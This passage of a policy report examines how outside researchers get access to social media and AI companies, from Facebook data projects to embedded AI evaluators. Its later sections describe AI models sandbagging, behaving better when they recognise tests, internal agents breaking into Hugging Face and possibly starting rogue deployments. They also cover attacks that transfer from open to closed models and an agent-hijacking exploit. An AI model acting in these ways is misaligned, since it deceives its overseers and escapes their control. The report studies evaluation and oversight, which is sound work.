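
Researchers could allow for the noise Facebook had added because they knew about it, but they did not know that people were missing from the data, and that kind of error does not cancel out in a large total. People who engage with political pages probably also read more political news, so the data would tend to exaggerate how much of it a typical American saw. The mistake lasted about a year and a half because the researchers had only Facebook's totals. Giglietto could catch it because Facebook had published a second set of figures.

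### Experiments during an election

Facebook's next big project let academics run experiments as well as study counts. The Facebook and Instagram Election Study changed what consenting users saw around the 2020 American presidential election, which nobody could have done without Facebook's cooperation. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 outside researchers, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a newsletter from CITAP, a research centre that employed one of them.

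The outside researchers controlled the studies' design, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the papers. Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them see raw data. These researchers gave up that access because they wanted no financial tie to Meta. Meta's employees ran the analyses while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen.

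The experiments gave mostly undramatic results:

| What changed for some users | Users studied | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Posts appeared in order of time, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; no detectable effect on polarisation |
| No reshared posts, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news and less knowledge of the news; no detectable effect on polarisation |
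| About a third less content from like-minded sources, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | No detectable effect on polarisation |
| Account switched off, for six weeks | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | Less political participation, mainly online |
| No political advertisements, for six weeks | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | No detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout |

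The first three experiments came out in July 2023, together with a study of the news that 208 million American adults saw on Facebook. That study found that liberals and conservatives saw largely different political news and claimed that Facebook's feed algorithm increased the separation. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in the journal Science, replied that the evidence did not support the claim about the algorithm. The experiment with advertisements, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, followed in 2025.

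These experiments answer a narrow question well. They show that changing one person's feed for a few months during an election campaign had little effect on that person's political attitudes. They cannot show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed, because each participant's friends, newspapers and politicians kept using the ordinary version. They also cannot show what effect years of using Facebook had already had.

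### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, was the project's official observer. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, read emails and drafts, and did 41 interviews. Writing in *Science* in 2023, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that others should not copy the arrangement, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta, by contrast, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that they had "full operational and intellectual independence".

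Wagner gave his reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics test new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could only switch existing ones on or off. This matters a lot for ethics because academics in such a study could find that Facebook did harm without being able to find a better design.

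The academics also depended on Meta's researchers to tell them what was possible, because outsiders who don't know what data a company stores can't ask for it precisely. Former employees told Wagner that these researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, and that another team was working with a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding.

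Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers suggested finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that those were probably the least likely to find large effects. The academics had their own reasons to agree, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But because of this order, the first headlines were largely favourable to Facebook.

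Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and Science also disagreed with Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested. The academics had refused to work with Meta's publicity staff and hired their own, which protected their papers but could not stop Meta from describing the results as it liked.

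Wagner's work is closer to what Mittelstadt asked for than any of the experiments are, because he observed how people inside and outside a company made decisions together. But he was studying the research project, and no outsider had similar access to the meetings where Facebook designed its feed.

### A feed that changed during the study

In September 2024, Science published a letter by Bagchi and colleagues about the chronological feed experiment. Facebook had made emergency "break glass" changes to its algorithm after the 2020 election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. According to Tech Policy Press, the original paper did not account for these changes, although they took effect during the experiment.

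The changes affected the comparison group, whose members used the ordinary feed. Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy sources normally make up 4% of what people see in the ordinary feed and 3.5% in a feed ordered by time. A researcher would conclude that Facebook's algorithm increases exposure to untrustworthy sources. If emergency measures temporarily cut the ordinary feed's share to 3%, the algorithm would appear to reduce that exposure in the same experiment.

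Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but Wagner told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed them, according to Courthouse News. The original researchers published a reply alongside the criticism. They and Meta said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, and Meta added that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions. The editor thought the paper did not need a correction, but wanted people to have the context before another election (Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*).

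Meta did not control the conclusions, but that only partly answers the criticism, because academics who are free to write whatever they like can still misjudge what their comparison group was seeing. The criticism is most serious for the finding about untrustworthy content. A paper can still accurately describe what happened in those three months, but the algorithm may not have the same effect in an ordinary year.

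### CrowdTangle

Meta could also end access altogether. CrowdTangle, a tool it bought in 2016, showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers and journalists used it to track false stories. Journalists also used it to list the Facebook posts with the most engagement, which often came from right-wing commentators. Facebook complained that these lists misrepresented what most people saw.

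Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before an American presidential election, although researchers had asked it to wait until after the vote. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some information that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts for posts. But researchers must apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms do not qualify. CrowdTangle's users had depended on Meta's willingness to keep it running, but European law now gives some researchers a right to data from large platforms.

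### How Anthropic summarises conversations

A conversation with a chatbot can reveal far more than a click on a link. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations without having anyone read them. It works in five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
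2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Researchers then see the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to written descriptions. They combined several imperfect safeguards instead, and found no private information in the groups from a test on 5,000 real conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy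 of the system with invented medical chats, and argue in *CLIOPATRA* that such safeguards are not enough without a formal guarantee.

Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports that sorts conversations by the work tasks they involve and publishes the totals. Outsiders can put these totals to new uses. For example, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares them with published figures on ChatGPT. It finds that people make little use of either chatbot for interpersonal tasks such as negotiating or caring for others, but use Claude relatively often for advising and teaching. However, outsiders have to work with the categories Anthropic chose. A table of occupations cannot show, for example, whether people who ask for legal advice go on to check it.

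### Linking records in a secure system

The 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by OpenAI staff and academic economists, also used AI models to classify messages so the researchers did not have to read them. It found that more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work by mid-2025.

The team linked some accounts to public employment information to see how use varied with people's jobs. It did this in what it called a data clean room, a secure system where researchers can run approved calculations on linked records without seeing or copying any individual's data. The team could take out results only for groups of at least 100 people. Because the records are linked, researchers can answer questions in a clean room that they couldn't answer from separate tables of totals. Independent researchers could use the same kind of system, but OpenAI, the subject of this study,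 employed many of the people who did the research.

### Outside questions about Claude

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford chose the research questions. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and Anthropic ran the analyses with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic paid for the runs and picked partners it already knew.

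Anthropic could review the partners' work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but the contracts left the partners free to publish inconvenient findings. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff read every group description before sharing it and removed or redacted groups that covered 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study, giving a reason each time. The company also published the totals the partners received, so other researchers can repeat the last stage of the analysis.

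Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from this material. The team could not identify anyone, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

Stanford's results came out first. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, and that people usually reworked what Claude gave them. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. Early results from Oxford suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that users pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Early results from METR suggest that newer models save programmers more time, although this relies on Claude's own estimates of how long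 a task would have taken without AI.

The main weakness is that nobody can check Claude's judgements against the real conversations. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, the public collection. Claude's answers at first agreed with theirs 56% of the time, so they rewrote the instructions until agreement reached 100%. But they measured agreement on the same examples they had used to improve the instructions, which may still fail on other conversations.

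WildChat was also a poor place to test questions, because its users do more casual and creative writing than Claude's users do. Some questions that worked well on it produced misleading groups when Anthropic ran them on real traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably misled Claude. The company warns that Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. Shao and colleagues' figure of 49.7% for conversations containing friction, such as misunderstandings, could therefore be too high.

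A summary can misstate a correct figure. Anthropic's summary of the Stanford study states that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Shao and colleagues give 56%, but only of the conversations they could assess, and 34% of conversations contained no task to act on. If the 56% refers to the other 66%, consequential work made up about 37% of all conversations, which is still a large share. Readers can check the summary against the paper because the paper is public.

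Donated chat histories could make the method easier to check, because researchers can read them with the donors' consent. Some are conversations with Claude. A team could first have Claude answer its questions about these conversations, compare those answers with its own, and report the error rate next to the results from Anthropic's data. Donors are unusual too, but they at least use the product under study.

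### Grants and free accounts

Companies also support outside research without sharing new data. In September 2026 OpenAI invited applications for $5 million in grants for research on teenagers and AI. Reviewers would judge proposals partly on whether they could produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings were favorable to AI companies. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) points out that OpenAI had announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers three weeks earlier, and that the release reached its last country on the day applications opened.

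Because of the timing, the researchers missed the chance to run a good experiment. If OpenAI had released the product in randomly chosen regions first, the researchers could have compared teenagers who had it with similar ones who did not. Grant money cannot recreate that comparison once everyone has the product.

OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published in November, offers free use of ChatGPT to up to 200,000 researchers. This may help them with their work and would make outside tests cheaper, but it gives them no information about how other people use ChatGPT.

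### A record of training progress

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released figures about how it builds its models. A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, before a company trains it to behave as an assistant. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and researchers often express this as perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

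In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve 12 days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which suggests that one company's openness can prompt a rival to follow.

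Outsiders quickly used the figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted 13 OpenAI models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and fitted a line with one bend. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

The cause of the jump is less certain. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. On that view, much of the jump was catching up and would not continue at the same rate. The commenter offered this as the simplest explanation to rule out first, which seems reasonable. Outsiders cannot determine the cause from the loss figures alone. They would also need to know how much computing power each model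 used and when OpenAI adopted each new method.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurements either, because the company tested the models on its own private code. It has a good reason to keep the code private, since a model trained on it would get a misleadingly good result. An independent tester could run the measurements under a confidentiality agreement.

### Who decides, who runs, who checks and who can stop

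| Arrangement | Who chose the questions | Who ran the analysis | Who could check it | Who could end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Academics, within the data supplied | Academics | Only Facebook could check the counts against its records | Facebook |
| 2020 election study | Academics, within Meta's limits | Meta's employees | Academics could check the code but not the raw data | Meta |
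| CrowdTangle | Its users | Its users | Anyone who looked up the public posts | Meta |
| Economic Index | Anthropic | Anthropic | Outsiders can reanalyse the totals only | Anthropic |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | OpenAI and its academic co-authors | The same team | Only people with access to OpenAI's data | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | The outside partners | Anthropic, then the partners | Outsiders can reanalyse the totals only | Anthropic |
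| OpenAI's loss record | Anyone | OpenAI measured; anyone can analyse | Only OpenAI can repeat the measurements | OpenAI can stop updating it |

Companies have found it easiest to let outsiders choose the questions. This is useful because a company may never think of an awkward question or may prefer not to ask it. But the academics who used Facebook's link data chose their own questions, and dozens of their papers still relied on records that left out half the American users.

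These agreements usually give too little weight to checking the data. Giglietto found the missing users by comparing two sources, and Bagchi and colleagues knew about the emergency changes because Facebook had announced them. Companies could make such discoveries less dependent on luck by letting an independent statistician compare a random sample of raw records with the totals that researchers receive. The researchers would not need to see any private data, but the statistician would need to see some, under the same legal duties as the company's own staff.

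A company also needs to be able to stop access quickly if private data leaks, but not to close a project because it dislikes the findings or its priorities have changed. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period, let the company suspend it only for a breach specified in the contract, and have an outsider decide any dispute. Social Science One's founders kept Facebook from vetoing papers, but they had no way to make it deliver the data on time.

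## How much access does each kind of question require?

The data companies have shared with academics mostly concerns how people use a product. Researchers cannot use it to learn what a model can do, how it arrives at an answer, or why a team decided to release it. More data of this kind would not help, because those questions require other kinds of access.

### Inside the model and around it

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

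- With black-box access, researchers can send inputs to a system and read the outputs, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face-analysis products.
- With grey-box access, they also get some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they can inspect the model's weights and follow its internal calculations, and they can train it further.
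- With outside-the-box access, they get information about how the developer built and runs the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale, but outside-the-box access is separate from it. A researcher can't learn who argued for a model's release from even a full copy of its weights, and can read the minutes of the launch meeting without ever having used the model.

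Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they may miss a fault that appears only with an unusual phrase. They also cannot study the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, they cannot tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. If only the filter blocked the answer, anyone who gets past the filter will get the instructions.

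Even a little internal information, such as a model's output probabilities, can greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose a hiring model answers "accept" or "reject" to each CV, and a well-qualified applicant has a 1% chance of rejection. A tester who sees only the answers could submit that CV 100 times and still have a 37% chance of never seeing a rejection. With access to the probabilities, the tester could read the 1% from a single query. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the final word depends on everything the model wrote before it.

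White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient, because software can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used such methods to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. They developed the attacks on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then found that they also worked on the closed models. Outsiders can therefore sometimes use white-box methods to find failures in a closed model without the company's help.

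Researchers who can train a model further (fine-tune it) can also look for abilities that its safety training has hidden. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough to bring those abilities back.

Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Black-box testers could compare thousands of answers and find no pandering, but a question they hadn't tried might still reveal it. With white-box access, they could record the model's internal activity in 1,000 conversations, half with self-described conservatives and half with self-described liberals, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from that activity alone. If the classifier did no better than chance on new conversations, the model probably wouldn't be representing the user's politics, and so could hardly adapt to them.

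That reassuring result seems unlikely, since a model that understands a remark about someone's politics will usually represent it somewhere. If the classifier succeeds, the testers still don't know whether the model uses the information. To find out, they would have to alter that part of the model's activity and see whether its answers change, which also requires white-box access.

Outside-the-box access helps researchers trace a fault to its source. For example, people who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Researchers can also learn from documents why developers chose one design over another, and what they did when their own tests found a problem. This kind of access is closest to what Mittelstadt wanted.

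### Structured access

A developer can let people study a model without handing it over. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an option between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it remotely, with limits on what they can do. Shevlane's main concern was to prevent misuse while keeping safe uses available.

In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager asked what access outside researchers need and proposed giving them the minimum sufficient for their work. They also distinguished between the things a researcher might do with a model, including sampling its answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it.

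Most APIs offer little beyond sampling, but a research API could let researchers run their own calculations on the model. They would send instructions, the developer's computers would carry them out, and only the results would come back. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because researchers could run any white-box test but could not copy the weights. In one proposed version, researchers would write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real system.

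Test results can themselves reveal a developer's secrets. An evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate these objections. Otherwise the developer could refuse any test it disliked by calling it a security risk.

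Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions hidden from developers. If the tests run on a developer's own computers, the developer could see the questions and train its model to pass. The pymetrics auditors kept their tests from the company for a similar reason.

### Time and trust

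The usefulness of access also depends on how long it lasts. Charnock and colleagues treat time separately from access to the model and information about it. They combine the latter two into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A month of black-box access could therefore be more useful than five days of white-box access.

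In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditors have to trust what the company tells them. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. Audits at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including governance records and interviews with staff, because a test of one model can miss risks that come from how the company uses it.

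The terms have become confusing as the classifications have multiplied. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of what an agent did, but not to the model's internals. A researcher who reports "grey-box access" might therefore have seen a model's probabilities or its users' conversations. Researchers should list what they could see and do, because readers can learn very little from the label alone.

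### Testing before release

Companies have offered evaluators several kinds of access without bringing them in-house. The simplest is research credits for free use of their models, which make black-box tests cheaper but don't give researchers any deeper access.

Some outside groups can also test a model before its release. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of this kind since the launch of GPT-4. The testers used early checkpoints, saved copies of a model from before its release, and their access varied with the test. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology tried models with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's written reasoning, which helped them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

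When a test was too expensive for outsiders to run, OpenAI asked them to review its methods instead. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. It did the retraining itself and spent several weeks sharing results and details with reviewers. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. This was a sensible use of the reviewers' time, although they had to rely on OpenAI's experiments.

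OpenAI also invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers even harmful requests. The specialists scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

Companies differ widely in the access they give outside testers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, asked companies about outside tests of a recent model. xAI had commissioned none before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but would not name them. OpenAI said the deepest access it had given for its o3 model was to a helpful-only or base version, and the longest access lasted more than two weeks. Neither Zhipu AI nor OpenAI reported letting outsiders fine-tune its model or inspect the model's internals.

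The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything from their work. They also treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. These terms gave OpenAI the power to approve whole reports, though it has since denied wanting that power. OpenAI offered to pay evaluators in money or credits regardless of their findings, and some declined.

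### What government testers found

Government institutes have had some of the deepest access of this kind. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, which would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

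UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, a helpful-only model, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. OpenAI also switched off selected protections and stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. The testers could therefore attack one part of the system at a time, which an ordinary user cannot do. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response.

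This is good evidence that modest extra access can be valuable, since the testers did not need the weights. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, and both sides wanted to fix these faults. It does not show how the company would respond to testers who asked why it had launched a product despite a warning.

### When the final checkpoint is too late

Evaluators have often received a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests done under these conditions miss three important sources of risk.

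A model can do harm while only its developer is using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a check before public release could not have prevented the attack. Apollo Research also worries that a model might secretly run copies of itself inside the developer's company or tamper with the training of its successor. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

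Some risks also depend on the company's procedures. The same model may be fairly safe at a company that monitors all of the model's work and acts on alerts, but dangerous at a company where nobody reads the alerts. Testers who receive only the model cannot tell which of these situations it will be used in.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of such awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Covert bad behaviour increased when researchers reduced this awareness and decreased when they strengthened it. When Apollo Research tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model misbehaved much less than earlier models but mentioned being tested much more, in one case greeting the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".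 Apollo therefore had less confidence in the improvement.

Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it wants to work inside AI companies and began a four-month pilot at OpenAI in November 2026. The incidents of 2026 still strongly support its points about internal use and company procedures. Testing earlier will not solve the problem of test recognition, however, because a model may recognise a test at any stage. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this problem, so that they can look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes.

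Earlier checkpoints help most when researchers also know what the developer changed between them. Testers with copies from before and after the GPT-4o update could have measured the increase in flattery. But OpenAI had made several changes at once, so testers would have needed a version trained without the thumbs-up reward to find out whether that reward was responsible.

Tests of the final version remain necessary because an early checkpoint may differ considerably from the model that customers get. These tests can also come too early to cover web search or other new tools that a company connects to the model after release. UK AISI suggests testing throughout a model's life, including after release, when such tools are added.

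### Security, cost and numbers

Deeper access makes leaks of dangerous details and trade secrets more likely, but developers can reduce that risk with temporary accounts, supervised rooms and limits on how much a tester may see. OpenAI, for example, limited how quickly Apollo could view the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

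Other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The comparison is fair, but a company needs its employees, and each outside tester adds to the risk they already pose.

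Deep access also takes up staff time and can delay a release, so few researchers will get it. If the company chooses who does, it may leave out its sharpest critics. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an access programme with an independent mediator, which would reduce this problem.

Basic access for many people has advantages that deep access for a few cannot provide. In a talk on *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre points out that any user, doctor, lawyer or journalist can report a flaw, and that together they bring knowledge of many professions and countries. A dozen evaluators with access to a model's weights could easily miss a mistake that a Kenyan midwife would notice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because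 it tests how the actual system behaves and can be used regardless of the system's internal design. Companies should therefore not treat an agreement with a few trusted evaluators as a reason to restrict everyone else.

### The least access that can answer a question

The following table assumes that researchers have enough time and that the records they need exist.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What would remain unknown |
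|---|---|---|
| Does the product treat groups differently? | Black-box, through an ordinary account or API | Why it does so, and how many people it has affected |
| How many people did it put at a disadvantage? | Records of its decisions and what happened afterwards, from the company or a customer | Why the developers built it that way |
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests, or does a filter block them? | Black-box, with the filter switched off | Whether further training would undo the refusals |
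| Could someone retrain the model to cause harm? | Permission to fine-tune it | Whether anyone is likely to try |
| Does the model use what it knows about a user's politics in ways its answers don't reveal? | White-box, directly or through a research API | Where it learned to do so |
| Which change in training made a chatbot flatter people? | Checkpoints, training records and versions trained without each change | Why the company released it |
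| Did managers override a warning? | Outside-the-box: launch records, messages and confidential interviews | Whether the warning was right |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside tests of the leading models have used checkpoints through an API. That access is enough for some of these questions, but it could never show whether managers overrode a warning. A researcher would need to see the original warning and its date, find out who received it, and interview the person who gave it and the managers who made the decision. The researcher would also have to choose which records to read, because the company could leave the warning out if it chose them.

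## What happened when AI companies let evaluators work inside?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company for a time to evaluate it, with access to its internal systems or staff. During 2026, AI companies let a few such evaluators read internal records and question staff. The companies invited them mainly to look for dangers in their models, and kept some control over what the evaluators could see and publish.

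### Four companies in one report

METR first tried a weaker form of this with several companies at once. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR assessed companies rather than individual products, so it could cover models that no customer had used.

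METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

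The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. But METR acknowledged that any company could withdraw before approving the use of its non-public information, and that METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four named participants started and then left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the report may make the industry look safer than it is.

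Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. It contested relatively few removals, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims, but only ones that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with the main question, so a careful author might have left them out anyway.

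METR's report lost more by avoiding obvious comparisons between companies. Comparisons gave the tests of face-analysis products much of their force, because each company could see that a competitor had done better. Readers of METR's report learn about the industry's risks but get little help in deciding which company manages those risks well.

Charnock and colleagues call a smaller project in March 2026 the first embedded assessment. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. An Anthropic employee had started the project separately from the four-company report.

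### A sound conclusion with weak support

METR also checks companies' arguments about their own safety. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

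METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds research up without automating all of it.

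METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report because its own tests and several weeks or months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate a key field. It said that from the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

Any evaluator could copy this habit of judging a conclusion separately from the argument for it. A company may be right that its product is safe but have no good grounds for saying so, and the same method could then mislead it about the next product. Anthropic's next product was more capable, and METR's largest study of the year examined the question it had accused Anthropic of overlooking.

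### The September pledges

After details of the attack on Hugging Face came out, the heads of the leading companies began to promise much deeper access. Dario Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. An open letter discussed below also cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in favour of the idea. General support commits a company to very little, and Google and Meta had arguably done more by taking part in METR's spring exercise.

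"Employee-like" access is ambiguous because employees' access varies, and a company's marketing staff, for example, probably cannot look at a model's training data. Charnock and colleagues therefore compare evaluators with the staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior researchers on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. They recommend that the company give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.

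Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of September that the promises might "not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few people, or if decision-makers ignored their findings. Apollo proposed that each assessment try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. An evaluator can test a claim such as "Our models have not tried to switch off their monitoring", but not "we take safety seriously".

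Testing a company's specific claims makes it harder for the company to dismiss an unwelcome result as a difference of opinion. But evaluators who only test claims may miss problems the company has made no claims about. Wu had made the same objection to auditors who start from a fixed list of values.

### METR inside Anthropic

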